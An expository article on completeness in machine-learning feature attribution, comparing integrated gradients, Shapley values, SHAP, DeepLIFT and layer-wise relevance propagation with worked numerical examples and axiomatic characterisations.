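# Completeness in feature attribution: when attributions sum to the change in a model's output

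## What does it mean for attributions to add up?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, an applicant's income) a score for its part in that output. Completeness requires these scores to sum exactly to the change in the output from a chosen starting point. Economists used a version of it to split costs before anyone applied it to neural networks. It goes by several names, one of which has a slightly different meaning.

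Here a model is a function $f$ that turns a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, called features, into one number. A classifier produces a score for each class, and attribution deals with one score at a time. A neural network computes $f$ in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values it receives by weights, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and usually passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives. Its $i$-th entry is the rate at which the output rises as $x_i$ rises and the other features stay fixed. In general, that rate holds only for small changes.

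An attribution is a vector of scores $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one per feature. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define it relative to a reference input $x'$, which they call the baseline. They argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause, so a network needs an input that represents absence. For object recognition, they use a black image. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents DeepLIFT, advises users to ask what the differences should be measured against. It uses an all-zero image for handwritten digits, because their background is zero, and the background frequencies of the four letters for DNA. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), an application to Earth-system models, uses the climatological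 mean of each input field, so the scores account for a departure from average conditions.

The total change is the output at the input minus the output at the reference, and completeness is the equation

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, interpret completeness to mean that the scores account for all of the change in the model's output. Completeness also puts the scores in the same units as the output. A score of 0.3 represents 0.3 of output, and a negative score means that the feature lowered the output. For this reason, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) ties the meaning of a score's size and sign to completeness.

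The equation is easiest to see in a linear model. Let $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$, with reference $x' = (1, 1)$ and input $x = (4, 2)$. The output goes from 6 to 13, a change of 7. The first feature rose by 3 and has weight 3, so it gets 9. The second rose by 1 and has weight −2, so it gets −2, and the two scores sum to 7. The bias of 5 is in both outputs, so it cancels. In general, feature $i$ receives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which seems the natural choice for a linear model.

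Curvature alone doesn't change this. Suppose $f$ is a sum of one-feature functions, $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, each of which may be curved. Sun and Sundararajan prove that exactly one complete attribution then satisfies two mild conditions: Additivity, by which the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the scores, and Dummy, by which a feature that a function does not depend on scores zero. Additivity lets us attribute each $f_i$ separately. Every feature except the $i$-th then scores zero by Dummy, so by completeness the $i$-th scores $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$. When features interact, more than one complete attribution can satisfy both conditions.

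### When features interact

Let $y = x_1 x_2$, with reference $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. Raising either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so scoring each feature by what it does on its own gives a sum of 0. Scoring each by how much the output would fall if that feature went back to zero gives a sum of 2. Completeness requires a sum of 1, which rules out both answers but allows $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, $(1, 0)$ and even $(17, -16)$. If the features move one after the other, the second to move gets the full change of 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) applies two standard methods to this example, Shapley values (which average over the orders) and integrated gradients (which averages gradients along the straight line from the reference to the input). Both give $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The paper then moves the reference to $(1,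 0)$. The total change is still 1, but integrated gradients now gives $(0, 1)$ because $x_1$ no longer moves. Both answers are correct, because each compares the input with a different reference.

Financial analysts get the same leftover when they explain why a portfolio did better than a benchmark, because each asset class contributes the product of its return and the amount invested in it. Sun and Sundararajan describe the standard practice as reporting one term for the change in the amount, one for the change in the return, and a "slack term" equal to the two changes multiplied together. The slack term makes the terms sum to the total change but yields no insight of its own. For $x_1 x_2$ from a zero reference, the slack term is the entire change.

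In their main business example, a firm buys a good from a foreign supplier. Its expenditure is $e = a \cdot p \cdot c$, where $a$ is the amount bought, $p$ is the price in foreign currency, and $c$ is the exchange rate. Between two quarters, $a$ goes from 4 to 5, $p$ from 1 to 12, and $c$ from 1 to 1.5, so expenditure rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The firm wants to divide this increase among the manufacturing department (which determines $a$), the procurement department (which negotiates $p$), and the currency market, perhaps to set bonuses.

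A naive method treats the function as if it were linear, with the partial derivatives at the final values as its weights:

- amount: $(5 - 4) \cdot 12 \cdot 1.5 = 18$
- price: $5 \cdot (12 - 1) \cdot 1.5 = 82.5$
- exchange rate: $5 \cdot 12 \cdot (1.5 - 1) = 30$

These attributions sum to 130.5. The completeness gap, which is the sum of the attributions minus the total change, is 44.5. *GNN-VIEW* reports such gaps as a percentage of the total change, which makes this one about 52%.

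Multiplying out the product shows where the extra 44.5 comes from. Starting from the initial values, the three changes contribute 1, 44 and 2 on their own, which makes 47. The two-way terms, which involve two changes, add 33.5, and the three-way term, which involves all three, adds 5.5, so the total is $47 + 33.5 + 5.5 = 86$. The derivatives at the final values already include the other features' changes, so the naive method counts every two-way term twice and the three-way term three times, which gives $47 + 67 + 16.5 = 130.5$. Using derivatives at the initial values instead leaves out the two-way and three-way terms and gives only 47. Sun and Sundararajan remark that no systematic choice of a single point for the derivative would work in general.

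### A small network to test methods on

Products are not the only place where this happens. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, small enough to work through by hand with any attribution method:

$$h = \max(0,\; 1 - i_1 - i_2), \qquad y = 1 - h.$$

The hidden unit is a ReLU with weights −1 and −1 and a bias of 1. The reference is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 1)$.

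| $(i_1, i_2)$ | $1 - i_1 - i_2$ | $h$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The total change is 1, and the hidden unit changes by −1. A complete attribution is any pair of scores that sums to 1, and most people would expect $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ because the two inputs play identical roles. Unlike in the product example, where neither feature could change the output alone, either input here is enough to produce the full change, and the second adds nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues call this saturation. At $(1, 1)$, setting one input back to 0 leaves $y$ at 1, and the gradient is zero. A method that uses only the neighbourhood of the input will therefore miss the change in output.

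### Six names, two totals

Several fields arrived at the condition separately, and machine learning inherited most of their vocabulary.

| Name | Where it is at home | What the scores sum to |
|---|---|---|
| completeness | integrated gradients | $f(x) - f(x')$ |
| summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT | $t - t^0$, for the output or any other unit $t$ |
| efficiency | game theory, Shapley values | the value of the full coalition |
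| budget balance | cost sharing | the cost |
| local accuracy | SHAP | $f(x) - \phi_0$ |
| conservation | layer-wise relevance propagation | $f(x)$ |

The first two rows differ only in scope, because Shrikumar and colleagues impose the condition on units inside the network as well as on the final output. "Delta" is the change in a unit from its value $t^0$ at the reference.

Efficiency has an implicit reference, the empty coalition, which earns nothing by convention in a cooperative game. The value of the full coalition is therefore already a change from that starting point. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives a stronger form of efficiency. If only the members of some group $T$ ever affect what a coalition earns, the payoffs within $T$ must sum to the value of $T$. This form implies Dummy, because adding a player who never affects earnings to $T$ leaves its value unchanged,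 so that player's payoff must be zero.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that proposed the attribution method SHAP. They write $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_0$ is the output when every feature is missing. This is completeness if $\phi_0 = f(x')$. In SHAP itself, $\phi_0$ is the model's average output over the data, which need not equal its output at any natural reference. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) likewise subtracts a mean of outputs when it uses many references. The average output can be far from the output at the average point. For the small network above and a data set with just two points, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the average output is ½, while the output at the average point $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ is 1. The attributions for the input $(1, 1)$ must therefore sum to ½ if the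 change is measured from the average output, and to 0 if it is measured from the output at the average point.

For a linear model, the average output equals the output at the feature means, and the constant $\phi_0$ should be that value. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models instead sets $\phi_0$ to the bias $b$ and scores each feature $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, its weight times its difference from its mean. These terms add up to the output only when the weighted means $w_i\mathbb{E}[x_i]$ sum to zero. For the earlier model $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$, with feature means $(1, 1)$ and input $(4, 2)$, the formula gives $5 + 9 - 2 = 12$, but the output is 13. The total is correct if $\phi_0$ is 6, the output at the means.

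Conservation differs from completeness in the total it requires. The 2015 paper *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through a network one layer at a time. The scores in every layer, down to the pixels, have to sum to $f(x)$ itself, with no reference output subtracted. Sarpong and Commey derive completeness from this condition and treat the two as preserving the same quantity, but the totals differ by $f(x')$, the output at the reference, and so match only when that output is zero.

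Often the output at the reference is close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing such a reference so that the scores can be read as dividing up the output itself. A black image usually works, and so does $(0, 0)$ for the small network, where $y = 0$. A bias makes the sum of the scores differ from the output. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* introduces relevance propagation through a linear model with a bias, in which feature $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$, and then requires the scores to sum to the output. In the model $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$ at $(4, 2)$, those contributions are 12 and −4, which sum to 8, but the output is 13 because it includes the bias of 5.

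### Why the reference cannot be dropped

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that no method without a reference can both sum to $f(x)$ for every model and satisfy an axiom they call Sensitivity. Sensitivity requires a feature's score to be zero at every input if changing that feature never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have.

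The name can be confusing because Sundararajan and colleagues have two sensitivity axioms. The proof uses Sensitivity(b), which is the same as Dummy. Sensitivity(a) says that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Completeness implies Sensitivity(a). In their example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with reference 0 and input 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. Since there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 1.

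For the proof, suppose the model returns the same constant $c \neq 0$ for every input. No feature changes the output, so by Sensitivity every score is zero. But completeness without a reference requires the scores to sum to $c$, which is a contradiction. With a reference, they only have to sum to the change in output, $c - c = 0$, so scores of zero satisfy both conditions.

Every model with a bias contains a constant function, though it would be odd to want one explained on its own. The proof still allows a method to confine itself to models whose output is zero at the zero input, or to give the constant its own score, separate from the features, as Lundberg and Lee do with $\phi_0$. Otherwise, the method has to assign the constant to the features. In $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$, someone would have to decide how much of the 5 belongs to $x_1$ and how much to $x_2$, and nothing in the model determines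 the split.

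## Which methods reach the total by averaging over paths or orderings?

Choosing a reference fixes the total change but not how to split it among the features. One way to split it is to move the features from their reference values $x'$ to their actual values $x$ and record how much of the output's change comes from each feature. The output starts at $f(x')$ and ends at $f(x)$ whichever route the features take, so the recorded changes add up to the total. Integrated gradients moves all the features together along a straight line. Shapley values move them one at a time and average over the possible orders.

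### Moving all the features together

Sundararajan and colleagues define the integrated gradients score of feature $i$ as

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

The integral is the average of the partial derivative over the line from the reference to the input. A feature's score is therefore the change in its value times this average. In a linear model the partial derivative is constant, so the score is again $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$.

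The straight line is one choice among many. Any smooth path $\gamma(t)$ that starts at $\gamma(0) = x'$ and ends at $\gamma(1) = x$ defines a path method, with scores

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

To see why every path method is complete, follow the output along the path. Let $g(t) = f(\gamma(t))$. By the chain rule,

$$g'(t) = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t).$$

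The path method integrates each term on the right to get one feature's score. The scores therefore sum to $\int_0^1 g'(t)\,dt$, which equals $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

The proof holds for a path of any shape, but the split between features depends on the shape. In the earlier example $y = x_1x_2$, with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, both features equal $t$ along the straight path, so each derivative is $t$ and each score is $\int_0^1 t\,dt = \tfrac12$. Changing one feature at a time gives scores of $(0, 1)$ if $x_1$ changes first and $(1, 0)$ if $x_2$ does, because the output changes only while the second feature moves.

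The score of $x_1$ is $\int x_2\,dx_1$, the area under the path in the unit square, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. Together the two areas fill the square. Paths that never turn back can give any split between $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and no others. A path that does turn back can give even the absurd split from earlier, $(17, -16)$, by moving $x_2$, then $x_1$, then going clockwise round the square sixteen times.

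The small ReLU network also gives the expected result. On the straight path, $i_1 = i_2 = t$, so the output is $2t$ until it reaches 1 at $t = \tfrac12$, and then it stays at 1. The derivative with respect to each input is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each input scores $\tfrac12$.

ReLU networks have kinks, where the derivative does not exist. A path that crosses a kink at a single point loses nothing, because one point adds nothing to an integral. Sundararajan and colleagues took it to be enough that the model is differentiable almost everywhere, but a path can also run along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, which Daniel Lundstrom and Meisam Razaviyayn published in its final form in 2025, gives the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The kink is the diagonal, and the straight path never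 leaves it, so the integrated gradients do not exist. What the definition needs is derivatives at almost every point of the path itself. (Software also replaces the integral with a finite sum, which makes the total approximate.)

### Moving one feature at a time

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the earnings of a group works without derivatives. It needs a value $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the features, meaning the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Put the $n$ features in some order and add them one by one. Each feature receives the change in $v$ at the moment it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all $n!$ orders:

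$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Completeness takes one line. With three features in the order 1, 2, 3, the amounts are

$$[v(1) - v(\varnothing)] + [v(1,2) - v(1)] + [v(1,2,3) - v(1,2)] = v(1,2,3) - v(\varnothing).$$

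Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to the same total for every order. The average over orders therefore has that total too. In the small network, the full change is attributed to whichever input moves first, and in the product, to whichever moves second. Averaging over the two orders gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ in both cases.

The value $v(S)$ depends on what it means for a feature to be absent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the name Baseline Shapley for the version that sets absent features to their reference values. Then $v(\varnothing) = f(x')$ and $v(N) = f(x)$, so the attributions sum to the usual total, $f(x) - f(x')$. Each ordering of the features gives a path along the edges of the box between $x'$ and $x$, so Baseline Shapley is an average of $n!$ path methods.

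SHAP instead defines $v(S)$ as the expected output given the values of the features in $S$. With no features known, this is the average output over the data, and with all of them known it is $f(x)$. The telescoping sum is then $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f]$, which satisfies Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy requirement.

The definition can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with a model that computes $y^2$ and ignores a second feature $x$. Nearly all the data is split evenly between $(x,y) = (1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and the point to explain, $(5,5)$, is very rare. The average output is about 2.5 and the output at the point is 25, so the scores must sum to about 22.5. Learning either that $x = 5$ or that $y = 5$ is enough to identify the point, so whichever feature comes first gets all 22.5. Averaging over the two orderings gives each feature 11.25.

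The same problem appeared in their diabetes data, where a linear model used three of ten features. Conditional expectations computed directly from the training data gave nonzero scores to the other seven. After the researchers added a little noise, so that patients no longer shared exact values, all ten features got identical scores, which still satisfied local accuracy. Treating the features as independent, as Lundberg and Lee do in several of their approximations, restores Dummy but can change the total. Suppose half the data is $(0,0)$ and half is $(1,1)$. The average of $x_1x_2$ is then ½, but drawing the two features separately gives ¼. For the input $(1,1)$, the scores sum to ½ in the first case and ¾ in the second.

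Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset of features, more than a billion for 30 features, so programs usually sample. If a program samples whole orderings and scores every feature in each, the attributions sum exactly to the change in output after even one ordering, because each score is the change from adding one feature and these changes add up to the total. The sampling methods that Lundberg and Lee describe estimate each feature separately, so their attributions sum to the correct total only on average.

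Kernel SHAP fits a linear function $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the values $v(S)$ by weighted least squares, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if not. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match $v$ exactly on both. The scores $\phi_i$ therefore sum to the difference between those two values however few other subsets the program samples, so an exact total is no evidence that it sampled enough.

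### Where the two methods disagree

Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley agree on the product and the small network, where the two features play identical roles. They often disagree elsewhere. Sundararajan and Najmi use $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(5,1)$, where the output rises by 216:

| | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ moves first | 125 | 91 |
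| $x_2$ moves first | 215 | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley (average of the two) | 170 | 46 |
| Integrated gradients | 180 | 36 |

The model's output depends only on the sum of the features, so a unit of $x_1$ has the same effect as a unit of $x_2$. Integrated gradients reflects this by splitting the total 5 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi find this split "a bit more principled" in this case.

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients are closely related. Suppose each feature's move from its baseline value to its input value is split into $m$ equal steps, the steps of all the features are shuffled together, and each feature's contribution is averaged over the shuffles. With $m = 1$, this is Baseline Shapley. As $m$ grows, a random shuffle advances all the features at nearly the same pace, so the path stays close to the straight line from baseline to input. For a smooth model, the result approaches integrated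 gradients.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a more extreme case, the function $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a zero reference and both features at 2. The Shapley value splits the total equally, which they consider naive given the shape of the function. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the total.

In some cases, though, integrated gradients looks worse than Baseline Shapley. One example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero reference and $x_2 = 1$. The smaller feature stays smaller along the whole straight path, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. When $x_1$ rises from ½ to 5, its score therefore drops from ½ to 0, although the output rises from ½ to 1. Under Baseline Shapley, the score of $x_1$ rises from ¼ to ½. Integrated gradients thus violates Demand Monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, the feature's score should not fall either. Sundararajan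 and Najmi include this property among the axioms that uniquely determine Baseline Shapley.

### Can axioms settle the choice?

Completeness can't single out SHAP or integrated gradients, because both methods satisfy it. The papers that introduced the two methods each gave a stronger set of conditions and a theorem that only the paper's own method satisfies that set, but both theorems are false as stated.

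Lundberg and Lee list three conditions. The first is local accuracy. The second, missingness, gives absent features a score of zero. The third, consistency, requires that a feature's score not go down if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every subset. An earlier theorem by the economist Peyton Young also required symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee argued they could drop. Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample adds features in the same fixed order for every model. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, with features that are otherwise almost always 0, the order 1, 2, 3 gives practically everything to $x_3$. These scores meet all three conditions but are far from the Shapley values of about ⅓ each. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) repairs the theorem by adding back a form of symmetry.

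*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves the classical version, in which the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies Dummy, efficiency, linearity and anonymity (the features' names don't matter). Consider a game that has value 1 if every feature in some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ get 0 by Dummy. Those in $T$ get equal amounts by anonymity, and these sum to 1 by efficiency, so each gets $1/|T|$. Every other game is a weighted sum of games like this, so linearity determines its attributions too. The product $x_1x_2$ from a zero reference to $(1,1)$ is the case where $T$ has two members.

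The gap in the original theorem affects an argument in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) about Saabas values, an older method for decision trees. The method follows the input down the tree and credits each change in expected output to the feature tested at that point. The resulting values sum to the total. The paper concludes that Saabas values must violate consistency because they do not average over all orders. That doesn't follow, because using a single fixed order also satisfies consistency. Saabas values do violate consistency, but the reason is that their order depends on the tree. Two trees can both compute "$x_1$ and $x_2$" while testing the features in opposite orders, and each feature's score then differs between the trees. Consistency, applied in both directions, requires equal scores for equal functions.

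Even the repaired theorem assumes that $v$ has already been chosen. Sarpong and Commey note that the axioms don't determine this choice, and the diabetes example shows how much depends on it.

The first step in Sundararajan and colleagues' argument for integrated gradients was the claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, Dummy and Implementation Invariance (the scores depend only on the function a network computes, not on how it computes it). But Baseline Shapley satisfies all four, and it averages over $n!$ paths instead of following one. The claim came from cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks guarantee neither condition. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore add Non-Decreasing Positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as the features move towards the input. This rules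 out $(17, -16)$. At least for smooth models, the methods that satisfy this condition along with completeness, linearity and Dummy are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never turn back.

The second step claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable features with the same reference value and the same input value get the same score. The trouble is that this condition has no force when the values differ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the path

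$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2},$$

on which features that move the same distance move in step, so symmetry holds. For $y = x_1x_2$ with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1, \tfrac12)$, however, it gives $(0.4, 0.1)$, while integrated gradients gives $(0.25, 0.25)$. Both sum to 0.5.

What rules this path out is a condition about units. If someone measures $x_2$ in halves, it runs from 0 to 1 like $x_1$, the path becomes straight, and the scores change to $(0.25, 0.25)$. Switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius should not change an explanation. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that with this condition, Affine Scale Invariance, the second step works. They also give three other sets of axioms that leave only integrated gradients:

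| Starting from | Conditions that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| single paths that never turn back | symmetry, Affine Scale Invariance |
| all methods | completeness, linearity, Non-Decreasing Positivity, Affine Scale Invariance, proportionality |
| all methods | completeness, linearity, Dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| all methods, on smooth models | a rule for products of powers, continuity |

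Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, as in the 5-to-1 split in the table above. Under symmetric monotonicity, if one model's output responds to feature $i$ at most as strongly as another model's output responds to feature $j$ at every point, then $i$'s score per unit of movement must be no larger than $j$'s. For ReLU networks, this condition needs slightly different wording because of the kinks. The rule for products of powers divides the change in $x_1^{100}x_2$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 100 to 1, and continuity extends the rule to any function with a Taylor series.

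Given these theorems, disagreement over methods becomes disagreement over axioms. Proportionality makes sense when the features are the same kind of thing, such as dollars from several investors, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems more natural there than in machine learning. They doubt that one method is best for everything. The $\min$ example supports this view, because someone who insists on Demand Monotonicity will reject integrated gradients, whatever other axioms it satisfies.

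### Trees, causes and hidden units

A decision tree's output is constant except at thresholds, where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the integrated gradients formula would give every feature a score of zero. *TreeIG* (Hentschel, 2026) keeps the straight path and replaces the integral with a sum over jumps. It follows the thresholds in the order the path crosses them and credits each jump in the output to the feature whose threshold is crossed. The output after one jump is the output before the next, so the sum telescopes to $f(x) - f(x')$, as it does for a single Shapley order.

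Suppose a tree returns 1 if $x_1 \ge 0.3$ and $x_2 \ge 0.6$, and 0 otherwise. Along the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the output changes only when $x_2$ reaches 0.6, so $x_2$ scores 1 and $x_1$ scores 0. Baseline Shapley would give each ½. If both thresholds were 0.5, the path would cross them at the same moment, and the method would not determine how to split the score. Hentschel suggests averaging over the orders of the tied crossings, which applies Shapley's idea at that single point.

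On a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the jump method left no gap beyond rounding error, whereas ordinary numerical integration with 1,000 points had a median gap of 86% of the total change. Hentschel also describes a version that needs no access to the tree. It evaluates the model at points along the path, finds the intervals where the output changes, and moves the features one at a time across each of those intervals to find the one responsible. The changes between successive points sum to the total change however coarse the grid is. But if two crossings fall in one interval of a coarse grid, the method can divide that jump wrongly among the features without affecting the total.

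A straight path also ignores the fact that some features cause others. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, work with gene expression, where one gene may regulate another and a model may read only the second. They let $x_2$ depend on its cause $x_1$, and the chain rule then splits its movement in two:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dt} = \frac{\partial \gamma_2}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial \gamma_2}{\partial \gamma_1}\frac{d\gamma_1}{dt}.$$

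The first term is the part of the change in $x_2$ that $x_1$ does not cause. The causal version credits this term's effect on the output to $x_2$ and the second term's effect to $x_1$. Suppose the model is $f = x_2$, each unit of $x_1$ adds 2 to $x_2$, and the features go from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients gives $(0, 3)$, while the causal version gives $(2, 1)$ because 2 of the 3 units of change in $x_2$ came from $x_1$. The causal version violates Dummy by design, since it gives credit to $x_1$ even though the model does not use it.

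The total is 3 in both cases because the method only regroups the terms of the same sum, so completeness holds for any causal graph, including a wrong one. If someone drew the arrow from $x_2$ to $x_1$ instead, the scores would be $(0, 3)$ and would still add up. But the graph greatly affects how the total is split. When Michiels and colleagues removed or reversed arrows in their experiments, the method got worse at finding the true causes, while adding spurious arrows did little harm. In practice they estimate the causal effects numerically, so in their synthetic tests the sum of the scores differed from the total change by up to about 0.2% of that change.

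The same proof applies to the hidden layers of a network. As the input moves along its straight line, the values of a hidden layer's units follow a path that is usually curved. The rest of the network is a function of those units, so a path method can score them instead of the input features. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, show that this gives the same scores as conductance, an earlier measure of the integrated gradients attribution that passes through each unit. The scores in any one layer sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, provided that everything the output depends on passes through that layer. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes a finer set of scores, one for each pair of input feature and hidden unit. Summing these over the units gives a feature's integrated gradients score, and summing them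 over the features gives a unit's conductance.

The guarantee applies only to the sum over all units in a layer. In a test on handwritten digits, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje reset the 10% of units that had moved furthest from their reference values and compared the change in the output with the sum of those units' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the mean error was about 458 for integrated gradients and 457 for gradient × input, which multiplies each unit's change by the gradient at the input and doesn't guarantee that the scores sum to the change in output. They caution against expecting similar results elsewhere, because gradient × input fails when units saturate.

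## How does a layer-by-layer method keep the total?

Integrated gradients needs the gradient at many points, and Shapley values need the output for many subsets of features. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network once on the reference and once on the input, then makes a single pass backwards from the output. At each unit, it divides the unit's change among the units that feed it. If the shares at each unit sum to that unit's change, the scores that reach the inputs sum to the change in the output.

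### Multipliers and their chain rule

The two runs give each unit $t$ its change from the reference, $\Delta t = t - t^0$. The contribution $C_{xt}$ is the part of $\Delta t$ that DeepLIFT credits to the change in an earlier unit $x$. The multiplier is the contribution per unit of change:

$$m_{xt} = \frac{C_{xt}}{\Delta x}.$$

It works like a slope, except that it covers the whole move from the reference instead of an infinitesimal step.

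Take a network with inputs $x_i$, hidden units $y_j$ and output $z$. Suppose we have the multipliers from each input to each hidden unit, and from each hidden unit to the output. DeepLIFT combines them with a chain rule:

$$m_{x_i z} = \sum_j m_{x_i y_j}\, m_{y_j z}.$$

To see that this preserves the total, assume that both steps are complete on their own. The inputs' contributions to each $y_j$ then sum to $\Delta y_j$, and the hidden units' contributions to $z$ sum to $\Delta z$. Add up the input scores and exchange the order of summation:

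$$\sum_i \Delta x_i \sum_j m_{x_i y_j} m_{y_j z} = \sum_j m_{y_j z} \sum_i m_{x_i y_j} \Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j z}\, \Delta y_j = \Delta z.$$

The inner sum over inputs equals $\Delta y_j$, which leaves a sum over hidden units that we already know is $\Delta z$. The same argument applies to each further layer, so the attributions sum to $\Delta z$ in a network of any depth.

The proof uses only the totals at each step, so different layers can use different rules to divide them into shares. Every rule must give no contribution to a unit that hasn't changed, because a multiplier times a change of zero is zero, and any credit given to that unit would be lost on the way back.

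The sum over $j$ in the chain rule matters most where a unit feeds several branches. Let $x$ go from 0 to 1 and feed two branches, $u = 4x$ and $v = -x$, with $z = u + v$. The output rises by 3. The backward pass returns 4 through $u$ and −1 through $v$, and the attribution to $x$ must be their sum, 3. Taking the larger value would give 4 and taking the mean would give 1.5, neither of which matches the change in output. The values add because each branch carries a different part of the effect of $x$. This holds however the branches later join, although the operation that joins them also needs a complete local rule.

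### The Linear and Rescale rules

For a linear step $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the bias $b$ cancels and the change is $\Delta y = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$. The Linear rule assigns $w_i \Delta x_i$ to input $i$, so the multiplier is the weight $w_i$.

The Rescale rule covers functions of a single input, $y = f(x)$, such as the ReLU. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its contribution to be $\Delta y$, so the multiplier is $\Delta y / \Delta x$. This ratio is numerically unstable when $\Delta x is close to zero, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative instead. This can leave a small completeness gap, since the derivative times $\Delta x$ only approximates $\Delta y$.

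These two rules are enough for the small network from earlier, $h = \max(0, a)$ and $y = 1 - h$, where $a = 1 - i_1 - i_2$ is the input to the ReLU.

| Unit | At the reference | At the input | Change | Multiplier to the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $i_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $a$ | 1 | −1 | −2 | ½ |
| $h$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

Each input's multiplier to $y$ is $(-1)(\tfrac12)(-1) = \tfrac12$, so the scores are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and sum to 1. The ReLU's derivative is zero at the input, but Rescale uses ½ because $h$ changed between the reference and the input.

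Rescale also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. A ReLU with a bias of −10 computes $\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 10.1$ the output is only 0.1, but gradient × input gives $x$ a score of 10.1, while just below $x = 10$ the score is 0. Shrikumar and colleagues treat the missing −10 as the bias's contribution. With a reference of 0, Rescale gives $x$ a score of 0.1, and this score rises continuously from 0 as $x$ passes 10.

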